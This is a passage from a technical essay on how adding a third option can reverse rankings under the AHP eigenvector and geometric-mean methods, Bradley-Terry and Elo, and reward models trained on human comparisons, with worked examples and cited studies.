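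The journal version, *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices* (Calvo and Mazurek, 2026), acknowledges that the effect was already known. Genest and colleagues had shown it in 1993, and Petróczy and Csató had named the missing property scale invariance. The paper adds an example in which first place changes. Item A beats B, C and D but loses to E, which ties with B, C and D. When every preference has strength 2, A leads E by 0.262 to 0.241. At strength 9, E leads A by 0.424 to 0.319.

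Strengthening every preference equally cannot change the ranking under the geometric mean. It raises every entry to the same power, which raises every row mean to that power and keeps their order. In the Formula One study, the power controls how unequally the teams share the prize money. Under the eigenvector method, Williams gets more money than McLaren when the power is below 1.5, and less when it is above. An organiser who raised the power past 1.5 only to widen the gaps would also change the order.

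Calvo and Mazurek also measured how often this happens in random tables, using 5,000 tables of each size. Increasing the strength from 2 to some whole number up to 9 changed the eigenvector's ranking in 5% of tables with four items and 95% of those with nine. First place changed in none of the four-item tables and 16% of the nine-item ones. These rates are probably much higher than in practice, because wins, losses and ties were equally likely and independent, so the items had no true order. Also, a single changed pair or broken tie counted as a change in ranking.

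The eigenvector method has other faults that the geometric mean avoids. *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (2019) proves that judging an item more favourably in one comparison can lower its rank. The ranking can also depend on whether the scores are calculated from how much better each item is than the others or how much worse. *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (2022) finds that this happens even in tables that pass Saaty's consistency test. These are good reasons to prefer the geometric mean, but it still ranks B ahead of A in the example at the start of this section.

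### What a consistency check can prevent

Saaty's test uses the eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$, which equals n if the table is consistent and is larger otherwise. The consistency index is

$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max}-n}{n-1},$$

and the consistency ratio (CR) divides it by the average index of random tables of the same size. The usual rule accepts a table if the ratio is below 0.10. The example with A, B and C has an eigenvalue of 3.039 and an index of 0.019. For three items Saaty's random average is 0.58, so the ratio is about 0.03, well within the limit. NASA's six features, at 0.08, also pass.

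With three items the check works fairly well. If the ratio is below 0.10, the judgements disagree by a factor of at most about 2.8, so the method changes each of them by a factor of at most 1.4. That is too little to reverse a preference of 2, the weakest on Saaty's whole-number scale. The reversal of A and B needed a preference of 1.2, which that scale does not allow.

This protection disappears in larger tables, because the ratio is an average. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, give an example with five items, here called V to Z, and a ratio of 0.07. The judge rates W twice as good as V, but the other items favour V:

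| Basis of the estimate | V's ratio to W |
|---|---|
| Direct judgement (counts twice) | 0.5 |
| By way of X | 1.5 |
| By way of Y | 1.25 |
| By way of Z | 4 |

The eigenvector method scores V above W, 0.341 to 0.313, but when Z is removed it scores W above V, 0.421 to 0.344. The geometric mean produces the same reversal. The judge rated V four times as good as Z and W equal to Z, which implies that V is four times as good as W. But the judge directly rated W twice as good as V, so the judgements conflict by a factor of 8. No other three items in the table conflict by a factor of more than 3, so the table's average inconsistency looks acceptable.

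A stricter limit on the consistency ratio would not solve the problem. Replacing the judge's ratios for A, B and C with their square roots would bring the consistency ratio below 0.01, but B would still lead. Furtado and Johnson use the same method to show that a table can be arbitrarily close to consistency without reducing the number of direct preferences that every ranking must contradict.

Limits on inconsistency can protect only the stronger preferences. *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation* (Mazurek and Kułakowski, 2019) proves that, under both scoring methods, a direct preference is safe from reversal if it is stronger than the largest factor by which any three judgements in the table conflict. That factor is 1.8 in the first example, so the preferences of 2 and 3 over C are safe, but the preference of 1.2 for A over B is not.

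To measure how often the final scores contradict weaker preferences, Mazurek and Kułakowski generated tables from random scores between 1 and 9 and multiplied or divided each ratio of scores by a random error of up to 4. Even when the consistency index was below 0.10, the final scores contradicted about 10% of the direct preferences. Above 0.10, they contradicted 13% to 19%, depending on the size of the table. Each contradiction is also a rank reversal, because the preferred item would rank higher if only those two were compared.

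The choice of scoring method made almost no difference in that simulation. It mattered more when Furtado and Johnson filled their tables entirely at random. With ten items, the eigenvector ranking then contradicted 42% of the direct preferences, and the geometric mean ranking contradicted 37%. So the method seems to matter most when the judgements contain little information, and in that case a better method cannot improve the ranking much.

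The consistency ratio also depends on the number the analyst uses for "better". In Calvo and Mazurek's simulation, 72% of random nine-item tables passed the check when "better" counted as 2, because judgements of 2, 1 and ½ can't conflict by more than a factor of 8. When they drew the strengths from 1.2 to 9, none of the 5,000 seven-item tables passed. A crew that answers only "more", "less" or "equally important" can therefore pass the check with random answers if the analyst scores "more" as 2.

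### Correcting judgements as they come in

Ishizaka and Siraj propose checking each answer while the judge fills in the table. Once there are enough comparisons to link two items, their program calculates the value that the earlier answers imply for that pair. It flags the new answer if the implied value lies outside a band around it, and the judge can then revise the new answer or the earlier ones. The band is 63.2% either way for three items and narrows to 55.3% for nine. They chose these limits by simulating random tables, so that about three-quarters of the tables would have a consistency ratio below 0.10.

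The program would have flagged the conflict over Z. If the judge had already rated W twice as good as V and equal to Z, those answers would imply a value of 0.5 for V against Z, far outside the band around an answer of 4. The weak preference for A over B is harder to protect, because the result depends on which question comes last. If the judge compares A and C last, the earlier answers imply 3.6, which is outside the band of 0.74 to 3.26 around the answer of 2, so the program flags the answer. If the judge compares A and B last, the implied value of 0.67 is inside the band of 0.44 to 1.96 around the answer of 1.2, so the program accepts the same three judgements.

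Ishizaka and Siraj acknowledge that the order of the questions may matter. They also warn that a wide band around a weak preference can include values that reverse the preference, and suggest a limit of 50% for judgements of 2. For the preference of 1.2, the band would have to be narrower than 17% to exclude such values.

Software can also rule out this kind of reversal by automatically changing the judge's answers to make the table fully consistent. But in experiments that Ishizaka and Siraj cite, people preferred the scores calculated from their own inconsistent answers to those calculated from the corrected answers.

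## When a Bradley-Terry ranking depends on the opponents

Votes can fill the same kind of table as a judge's ratios. If B wins 80% of its contests with C, the odds are 0.80 to 0.20, so B counts as four times as good as C. In general, an item that wins with probability $p$ gets the entry $p/(1-p)$, and its opponent gets the reciprocal. The AHP's consistency condition, applied to these odds, is the assumption of the Bradley-Terry model. The table of odds is therefore inconsistent exactly when the model is misspecified, and a third item can then reverse the order of two others under either method.

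Gyarmati, Orbán-Mihálykó and colleagues (2022), in *The incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process and Bradley-Terry model*, prove the equivalence, which holds even if some pairs never meet, provided a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. They also show that with consistent odds, the Bradley-Terry fit, the geometric mean and Saaty's eigenvector all give the same scores. In one example, items 1 and 4 each win two-thirds of their contests with items 2 and 3, and the remaining contests are even. All three methods give items 1 and 4 scores of 1/3 each and items 2 and 3 scores of 1/6 each.

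Bradley-Terry, the geometric mean and the eigenvector method give different scores when the odds are inconsistent. Gyarmati and colleagues took four items with consistent odds, lowered the best item's chance of beating the second-best from 73% to 53%, and changed nothing else. The best item's score was then 0.466 under Bradley-Terry, 0.484 under the geometric mean and 0.485 under the eigenvector method. The order stayed the same in this case, but the methods can also produce different orders because Bradley-Terry reconciles conflicting results differently.

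### Predicted wins and actual wins

The fitted scores minimise a sum in which every vote contributes $\log(1+e^{-(s_{\text{winner}}-s_{\text{loser}})})$. Write $P_{ij}$ for the model's chance that item i beats item j. If we raise $s_i$ slightly, the term for a match that i won against j falls at the rate $1-P_{ij}$, and the term for a match that i lost to j rises at the rate $P_{ij}$. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of matches between i and j, and $W_i$ the total number of matches that i won. Adding up all of i's matches gives the slope of the whole sum:

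$$\sum_j n_{ij}P_{ij} - W_i.$$

At the minimum this slope is zero for every item, so

$$W_i = \sum_j n_{ij}P_{ij}.$$

In words, each item has won exactly as many matches as its fitted score predicts. From the match data, this condition uses only each item's number of wins and how often it met each opponent. It has no separate term for which opponents the item beat.

Now suppose that every pair meets the same number of times, $n$. Dividing by $n$ and adding ½ for an imaginary match of i against itself gives

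$$\frac{W_i}{n}+\frac12 = \sum_k \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_k)}},$$

where k runs over all the items, including i. The right-hand side rises with $s_i$ and is the same function for every item. An item with more wins must therefore have a higher score, and the ranking is simply the ranking by average win rate. This is the Borda count again.

The numbers of matches can differ as long as all items draw their opponents from the same mix. If the mix contains one item twice as often as the rest, results against that item count double. Halpern and colleagues prove this version for reward models, where the mix is the distribution from which developers sample the responses to compare.

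Ernst Zermelo derived the condition on wins in 1929 while working on tournament results. According to a note in *Paired comparisons analysis*, he already knew that the resulting ranking matches the ranking by total score. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the condition in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech restated it later. Halpern and colleagues write that all of them assumed that the true probabilities follow the model. The derivation above doesn't use that assumption, so the link to average win rates also holds when the model is wrong. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly this form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to reward learning in 2023.

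Developers often add a penalty for large scores, because an item that has won all its matches would otherwise have no finite score. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, with this penalty, an item's observed average win rate equals its predicted average win rate plus a multiple of its score. That sum still rises with the score, so the penalty shrinks the gaps between items without changing their order.

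Bradley-Terry and the geometric mean can rank the same items differently. Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. The geometric mean multiplies odds. B's odds against C are 49 to 1, more than five times A's 9 to 1, which outweighs A's advantage over B in their own matches, so B comes first. Bradley-Terry adds up wins. Over 100 matches per pair, B wins eight more than A does against C but finishes twenty behind A in their own matches, so A comes first, with an average win rate of 75% to B's 69%. A Bradley-Terry ranking is therefore less sensitive than a geometric mean ranking to lopsided results such as McLaren's against Sauber in the Formula One data.

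### An item that beats every opponent and comes second

Bradley-Terry can still reverse the order of two items when a third is added. Suppose that with unlimited votes A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. A ranks above B when only those two are compared. If C is added and each pair has the same number of matches, A's average win rate is 0.55 and B's is (0.45 + 0.80)/2 = 0.625, so B ranks first even though A beats both B and C more often than not.

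Consistent odds would require A to beat C at 1.22 × 4 = 4.89 to 1, or 83% of the time. Since the true figure is 55%, no scores match all three results, and the fit has to compromise:

| | True chance | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55.0% | 44.8% |
| A beats C | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| B beats C | 80.0% | 69.8% |

Every fitted chance is off by about 10.2 percentage points, but the errors cancel for each item. A's fitted chance is 10.2 points too low against B and 10.2 points too high against C, so its total is right. Bradley-Terry resolves the conflict by adjusting each chance by the same number of percentage points, whereas the geometric mean would adjust by equal factors. Here the adjustment moves A's chance of beating B below one half.

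Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another function of the score difference would not help. Gyarmati and colleagues also discuss the Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) studies how to test whether comparison data fit any model in this family. None of these models fits this example, because A does equally well against B and C. B and C would therefore need equal scores, but then B could not beat C 80% of the time.

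The voters behind these figures may be perfectly consistent. Suppose that A writes short answers while B and C write long ones, and that voters care about length first. If 55% prefer short answers, A beats both B and C with 55%. B is more accurate than C, and 80% of voters in each group notice. The population then looks like this:

| Ranking, best first | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 44% |
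| A, C, B | 11% |
| B, C, A | 36% |
| C, B, A | 9% |

No voter's preferences form a cycle, and neither do the majority preferences. The model fails because it gives each item a single score, while voters compare A with the others by length and B with C by accuracy. Similarly, the diner compares two restaurants with each other by food, but compares them with a third mainly by price.

B's first place can be defended if C is an option that people care about. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, and B fits that description, since only 11% of voters rank it last, compared with 45% for A. But if the choice is between A and B, 55% want A. With unlimited votes, that figure is already exact, so B's success against C adds no evidence about which of the two people prefer. In a table of noisy judgements, by contrast, an indirect comparison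 can correct an error in the direct one.

Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, describe a milder case with automatic scores instead of votes. On three test questions, system A scores 1, 2 and 3, and system B scores 2, 3 and 1. B leads because it does better on two of the three. If system C is added with scores of 3, 1 and 2, it beats B on two questions but loses to A on two, so the three form a cycle and tie. (The paper prints C's scores as 3, 2 and 1, but then C would draw with both A and B, and B would stay ahead.) Peyrard and colleagues looked for such triples in 296 evaluations of systems for translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue, and found none when there were more than ten test questions.

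This is reassuring for their setting, where a single automatic metric scores every system on the same questions. It is weaker evidence about human votes, because voters can apply different standards to different pairs. A search for cycles would also miss the reversal of A and B above, which happens without a cycle. Peyrard and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by comparing two systems at a time, which their software can do. Each comparison is then independent of other systems, but the comparisons give no ranking when they form a cycle.

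### When the opponents do not matter

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the choice of opponents has no effect on the ranking given unlimited data. Item i then wins the share $P_{ij}$ of its matches with j implied by the true scores. Its total number of wins is $\sum_j n_{ij}P_{ij}$, so the true scores satisfy the condition on wins for any values of $n_{ij}$. Gyarmati and colleagues prove that the fit recovers these scores even when some pairs never meet, as long as the remaining matches connect all the items. If A had beaten C 83% of the time in the example, A would have stayed ahead of B no matter how many matches it played against C.

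Misspecification makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one. If A and B face the same mix of opponents, a newcomer can put B ahead only if B's advantage over A against it outweighs A's lead in their direct matches. That lead is 10 percentage points (55% to 45%), so with equal numbers of matches, B has to do more than 10 points better than A against the newcomer. In the example, B does 25 points better against C. A near-copy of C would add another 25 points to B's advantage, which is why near-clones cause problems in reward learning.

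### How often each pair meets

A reversal also depends on the number of matches. Let A and B meet once for every $q$ matches that each of them plays against C. A's wins are then proportional to 0.55 + 0.55$q$ and B's to 0.45 + 0.80$q$. A and B face the same mix of opponents, so the one with more wins has the higher score, and B overtakes A when

$$0.45+0.80q > 0.55+0.55q, \quad\text{that is, when } q>0.4.$$

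For every 1,000 matches between A and B, the fitted scores imply the following:

| Matches that A and B each play against C | Fitted chance that A beats B | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 35 |
| 200 | 52% | 16 |
| 400 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 45% | −36 |
| 5,000 | 32% | −128 |

As the number of matches against C grows without limit, the fitted chance that A beats B approaches 23%, although A still wins 55% of their matches.

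C is on the list in every row except the first, and the preferences are the same in every row. So a leaderboard operator can reverse the order of A and B by showing C more often, without adding or removing a model. Collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't remove the effect, but makes the ranking settle more firmly on the order those proportions imply. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out the effect either, because it usually describes how much the scores would vary if the operator collected new votes with the same schedule.

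If A and B meet different mixes of opponents, the Bradley-Terry ranking no longer follows raw win rates. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of human votes on language models. In the first, 11 models played between 501 and 529 matches each, and the Bradley-Terry ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by win rate. In the second, from Chatbot Arena, 57 models played between 954 and 30,416 matches each, and the correlation was 0.91.

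The Bradley-Terry model is meant to produce part of that difference. An AI model that has faced only weak opponents has an inflated win rate, and the condition on wins corrects for this because a given number of wins against weaker opponents implies a lower score. But the correction relies on the fitted probabilities, so it is wrong if they are wrong for those opponents.

Daynauth and colleagues also measured how often the rankings agreed with direct majorities. They took every triple in which one model won most of its votes against a second, and the second won most of its votes against a third. Bradley-Terry ranked the three in that order for 77% of the triples in the arena data and 57% in the balanced data. Misspecification doesn't explain all the failures, because a cycle always produces some, and the balanced data have only about 52 votes per pair, so many of the majorities may be due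 to chance. Still, the rankings often contradict the head-to-head votes, as B's first place does in the example.

### Luce's axiom and the refitted scores

The Bradley-Terry model can violate stability even though it is built on Luce's choice axiom, with its constant ratios. Within any one fit, the model respects the axiom, because the formula for a match between A and B uses only their two scores.

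The scores are estimates, however, and adding C means estimating them again from a larger set of votes. In the example, both fits satisfy the axiom, but A's strength (in Luce's values, $v=e^s$) is 1.22 times B's in the first fit and 0.81 times B's in the second.

If the voters' choices satisfied the axiom, the two fits would agree, given enough votes. Because the choices don't satisfy it, each fit is only the closest approximation to the matches it includes, and that approximation changes with the set of matches. The model's predictions therefore satisfy the axiom, but its estimates still depend on the data about C.

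### Matches between other items

In a larger tournament, the order of A and B may even depend on matches that involve neither of them. In 1980, the economist Ariel Rubinstein used a condition that rules this out. González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann named it independence of irrelevant matches in *Paired comparisons analysis* (2014). Under this condition, a change in the matches between C and D cannot affect the order of A and B.

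This is narrower than stability because it covers only matches between third parties, so it applies only when there are at least four items. It doesn't apply when C joins in the example, because all the new matches are against A or B. A Bradley-Terry ranking satisfies it whenever all pairs meet equally often, since the order of A and B then depends only on their own wins. Even then, the ranking can reverse when an item joins.

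With incomplete schedules, the condition conflicts with another reasonable requirement. Csató (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, considers self-consistency, which requires that an item rank higher than another if it does better against equally strong opponents, or equally well against stronger ones. The method's own ranking determines which opponents count as stronger. Csató proves that no ranking method can satisfy both conditions, using a case with only four matches:

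| Match | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | draw |
| B against C | draw |
| D against A | draw |
| C against D | D wins |

A has done better than C, because both drew with B, but A drew with D while C lost to D. Similarly, D has done better than B. A and B each have two draws. If B ranked at least as high as A, D would rank above C, so A's opponents (B and D) would be stronger overall than B's (A and C). But equal results against stronger opponents would put A above B, a contradiction. So A must rank above B.

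If C had beaten D instead, the same argument would put B above A, so the order of A and B depends on a single match that neither of them played.

The Bradley-Terry model does the same. If we count each draw as half a win, the fitted scores are 0.89 for D, 0.30 for A, −0.30 for B and −0.89 for C. The model gives A a 64% chance of beating B, although their only match was a draw. If C and D's result were switched, the whole ranking would reverse.

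I find it hard to call that match irrelevant. A drew with a player who went on to win, and B drew with one who went on to lose, so the result is evidence about the strength of their opponents. González-Díaz and colleagues, whom Csató quotes, likewise call independence of irrelevant matches "a property one would rather not have" when players have different opponents. In their comparison of ranking methods, Bradley-Terry was among the best on the properties they considered.

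A weaker condition remains reasonable. If A and B have met every other item equally often, results among the others should not affect which of the two ranks higher, since they don't show which did better against the common opponents. Csató proves that the least squares method, which is related to the geometric mean, satisfies a condition of this kind. Bradley-Terry satisfies it too, because the same function then relates score to wins for both A and B. An arena could thus prevent results between other models from changing the order of a close pair by matching both models with the same opponents equally often. The choice of opponents could still change the order, as the example with C shows.

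*On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2015) distinguishes changes in the results of outside matches from changes in their number, and finds that under several methods, changing only the results can alter how two items rank against each other. The four-match example shows this for Bradley-Terry, since only the result between C and D changes. In an arena, both usually change, because each new vote between two models adds a match and its result.

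### Elo and recent opponents

An Elo system that updates ratings after every game has all these problems, and its ratings also depend on the order of the games. If the mix of matches is stable, the updates average to zero when each item's expected wins equal its actual wins, which is the same condition that Bradley-Terry scores satisfy. So with a small update factor $K$, Elo ratings fluctuate around the Bradley-Terry scores for that mix. In the example with equal numbers of matches, B would usually be ahead of A.

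The ratings never settle, though, because each game partly overwrites the earlier ones. For a player with $K=32$ who meets evenly matched opponents with fixed ratings, a one-point difference in the player's rating before a game shrinks to about 0.95 points after it, and to half a point after about 15 games. Old results fade at that rate, so the ratings depend mainly on the recent mix of opponents. If A and B play each other for a while and then meet only C, their ratings drift towards what their results against C imply, and B passes A. If the matches against C come first and those between A and B last, A is likely to finish ahead.

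A Bradley-Terry fit to the whole record gives the same ranking in both cases. In the arena data that Daynauth and colleagues studied, Elo kept 68% of the triples in the order of their direct majorities, and Bradley-Terry kept 77%. They also found that Elo's results varied markedly with $K$. A smaller $K$ makes the ratings less dependent on recent matches but slower to reflect a new model's strength.

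## Reward models and the responses they were trained on

A trained reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. If two responses score 2.1 and 1.4, adding a third doesn't change those scores. Adding candidates when the model is used therefore never reorders the existing ones, unless a developer rescales the scores within the group, as in GDPO.

Some developers instead use a judge, often another language model, that compares responses directly. If the judge reads two responses at a time, its verdict doesn't depend on a third response. But a developer who wants a ranking has to combine the verdicts, and if the ranking counts wins, adding a candidate can reverse the order of two others. A judge that reads a whole list at once offers even less protection against reversals, because the other responses may affect how it rates each one.

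The other responses affect a reward model's rankings earlier, when developers collect the comparisons for training. Two developers could ask the same people about the same two responses and get the same answers, but still train reward models that rank those responses in opposite orders because the rest of their data differs.

### A response that nobody ranks first

Suppose annotators (the people who compare responses for a developer) judge three answers to a history question. Answer x is short, y is long, and z is the same as y except for a wrong date. Fifty-five percent of the annotators prefer short answers and rank the three x, y, z from best to worst. The other 45% prefer long answers and rank the three y, z, x.

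If the data contain only x and y, x wins 55% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. With z in the data and every pair compared equally often, the win rates are:

| | Against x | Against y | Against z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| y | 0.45 | | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| z | 0.45 | 0.00 | | 0.225 |

A fitted Bradley-Terry model that can give each response any score ranks the responses by average win rate, so y now comes first. The reward for y is 0.53 higher than for x, which implies that y beats x 63% of the time, although 55% of annotators prefer x. Each annotator's preferences are consistent, as in the earlier example with short and long answers.

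Rankings can suggest how strongly annotators feel, but this evidence depends on which responses the developer happened to include. With z in the set, the argument for y is that the annotators who prefer long answers put even the flawed z above x, which suggests that they dislike x strongly, while the others put nothing between x and y. If the developer replaces z with w, a copy of x with a wrong date, the annotators who prefer x rank the answers x, w, y, and those who prefer long answers rank them y, x, w. The average win rates become 0.775 for x and 0.45 for y, and now the annotators who prefer x seem to feel strongly.

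Comparisons between only two responses also don't show how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues describe two populations in which response b beats response a two-thirds of the time. In the first, each person chooses b two times in three. In the second, half the people almost always choose b, and the other half choose a about two times in three. The average preference for b can be far stronger in the second population, even though the win rates are identical.

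### Near-copies in the training data

Language models often give the same answer many times in slightly different words, so training data probably contains clusters of near-copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near-copies depends as much on how developers sampled and filtered the responses as on what people prefer.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy hardly changes any reward. Let $r$ be the rewards before the addition and $r'$ the rewards after it. For every set of responses $M$ and every tolerance $\delta>0$, there must be a distance $\varepsilon>0$ such that, whenever a new response $x'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some $x$ in $M$,

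$$|r'(x)-r'(x')|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(y)-r(y)|\le\delta \ \text{ for every } y \text{ in } M.$$

The first condition gives the original and its copy nearly the same reward. The second leaves all the existing rewards nearly unchanged. The distance might be measured between the responses' embeddings.

The definition applies only if the observed win rates equal the true ones. Otherwise, comparisons with the copy would add information, so changing the rewards could improve them. Procaccia and colleagues also assume that each annotator chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with personal rewards that change gradually with the distance between responses. A response therefore beats its near-copy about half the time.

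The new definition is stricter than a ban on rank reversal because it limits changes in the rewards themselves. Tideman's 1987 condition for elections, which inspired it, limits only changes in who wins. But the new definition doesn't cover added responses that differ from everything already in the data.

The standard method, a Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty for large scores, fails the test. The proof uses three groups of annotators. Their preferences appear here as Luce values, so someone who values one response at 10 and another at 1 chooses the first at odds of 10 to 1:

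| | Group 1 (40%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| b | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| c | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Overall, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. If we count a contest between a response and itself as half a win, the average win rates are:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a copy of c | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
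| With a copy of c | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Copying c adds another opponent that usually loses to b and usually beats a. This helps b overtake a but barely affects c, whereas in Belton and Gear's example, copying B hurt B itself.

Copying can't reverse the order if there are only two distinct responses. If x is compared with any number of exact copies of y, x wins 55% of its contests with each copy. Each copy wins 45% of its contests against x and 50% against the other copies, so its average stays below one half. The wrong date in z matters because it makes y certain to beat z, whereas y would beat an exact copy of itself only half the time.

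Developers can merge exact copies of a response before training. Near-copies are harder to handle this way because developers need a cut-off for how similar two responses must be to merge them. A tiny difference in wording near that cut-off could decide whether a response is merged or counted as new, and so still shift the rewards.

### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted fit, which chooses the rewards that minimise

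$$-\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,p_{ij}\log\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i r_i^2.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that i wins against j, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for large rewards. The weight $w_i$ is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to i than to any other response in the data (i's cell in a Voronoi diagram). Unusual responses therefore get larger weights than responses in crowded regions.

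The paper illustrates this with a square whose sides have length 1. Three responses sit at its corners, and a fourth then appears close to one of them:

| Position | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of the original's weight. This does little harm because the two have similar win rates. Their combined weight is 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the original alone, and this difference would shrink to zero as the copy became more like the original.

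The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted average win rate. Suppose a, b and c each have a weight of one third. If an exact copy of c is added, c and the copy get one sixth each, so all the averages stay the same and a remains first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones under their assumptions.

The weighted fit doesn't prevent other reversals. If x, y and z are equally far apart, they have equal weights, and adding z still puts y ahead of x. The fit can fail even if z lies right next to y, as a text that differs only in a date probably would. Suppose x has half the weight, and y and z have a quarter each. The weighted averages are 0.60 for y and 0.525 for x, so y still comes first. The proof doesn't cover this case because every annotator chooses y over z, and preferences therefore don't change gradually with distance.

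The result also depends on the choice of embedding, distance measure and space. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers must now decide when two responses count as close, instead of having to detect duplicates. The same problem arose in the AHP with tennis and hiking, which were copies only on the chosen criteria.

The choice of space matters because the weighted fit approximates a standard fit to data containing every possible response, using the nearest observed response in place of each missing one. This makes an even spread over the space the standard for a fair mix of opponents. But Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that in an embedding space, such a spread may include many points that don't correspond to any reasonable answer.

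### Describing Paris

Procaccia and colleagues also tested both methods on texts. They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. The same model then played three types of annotator:

| | 40% of annotators | 30% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really like | mildly interested | very uninterested |
| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really like |
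| Food | very uninterested | really like | mildly interested |

One dataset had 1,000 comparisons of descriptions on these three topics. The other also had 1,000 but added a fourth topic, restaurants, as a near-copy of food. The researchers converted the descriptions into embeddings and trained small neural networks to predict the rewards, averaging the results over 20 runs.

With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the average rewards of the three topics changed little between the datasets. This held under both definitions of the space of possible responses that the researchers tried.

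The theory predicts the reversal, because the annotators have the same pattern of preferences as the groups in the proof. If they always followed their instructions, the average win rates for romance and art would be 0.53 and 0.50 without restaurants, and 0.50 and 0.55 with them. The theory assumes many comparisons of every pair, but the study shows that the effect still occurs when a neural network has to generalise from texts that each appear in only one comparison.

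The study uses one prompt and simulated annotators, whose preferences the researchers chose. They asked for descriptions that focused on a single topic, and they note that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may be more balanced. They do not estimate how common the problem is in practice. For data in which each response appears only once, they suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one item, but they leave open how the choice of groups would affect the result.

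### How often each response appears

A reward model can reverse its ranking of two responses if a third appears more often in its training comparisons, just as showing a third model more often can reverse the order of two others on a leaderboard. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) proves that if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting rewards depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons.

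The proof starts from a pair whose fitted win probability is wrong. In the example with x, y and z, the fit gives x a 37% chance of beating y, when the true chance is 55%. The fit still predicts the right total number of wins for x, because it overestimates x's chance against z by the same amount. If the developer samples y more often, the two errors no longer cancel. The old rewards then predict too few wins for x, so the fit has to change. The same argument works for any misspecified case.

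The theorem guarantees a change in the differences between rewards, but not in the order. In this example we can work out when the order changes too. Let $q$ be the share of z among the sampled responses. Against an opponent drawn from x and y, x does 5 percentage points better than y does, and against z it does 45 points worse. So x stays ahead if

$$0.05(1-q) > 0.45q, \quad\text{that is, if } q<0.10.$$

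A developer's reward model ranks x above y if their language model writes the flawed answer 5% of the time, but y above x if it writes that answer 15% of the time.

Munos and colleagues contrast this with a model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. Given enough data and flexibility, this model learns that 55% of people prefer x to y, regardless of how often the other responses appear. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, the model's accuracy on a given pair still depends on how many similar examples its training data contains.

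### From the reward to the trained model

Developers use the reward to change how a language model responds, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, as Halpern and colleagues explain, the trained model gives each response y the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability under the original model and $\beta$ sets how strongly training follows the reward. Training therefore increases the relative probability of responses in the order of their rewards, and a large $\beta$ magnifies small differences.

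Suppose that x and y are initially equally likely and that $\beta$ is 10. A reward model trained without z puts x ahead by 0.20, so x becomes about 7 times as likely as y. A model trained with z in equal proportions puts y ahead by 0.53, so y becomes about 200 times as likely as x. Including z in the training data therefore changes which of the other two answers users are more likely to get, even if they never see z.

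*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) demonstrates such a switch with synthetic preferences. When the data contained two options, R and B, training on a learned reward produced a model that almost always chose B, which the majority preferred. When the data also contained a third option, G, the trained model almost always chose R.

Training also changes which responses the language model writes, and developers often collect new comparisons from the updated model. Suppose that z makes up a third of the responses in the first round. The reward model gives y the highest reward and z the lowest, so training makes z rarer. If z falls below 10%, a reward model fitted to the second round of comparisons gives x the highest reward. The second round of training then pushes the language model toward x instead of y, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed. Munos and colleagues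 cite this shift in the data as a reason developers have to relearn the reward model in each round.

### Choosing from longer lists

Developers can also ask annotators to pick the best of several responses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that this leads to a different error, similar to the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one kind of response, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. If a list contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular responses get 30% of the votes each and the third gets 40%. A reward model that applies Luce's rule to the whole list therefore gives the less popular kind the higher reward, although it gets the order right when trained on pairs.

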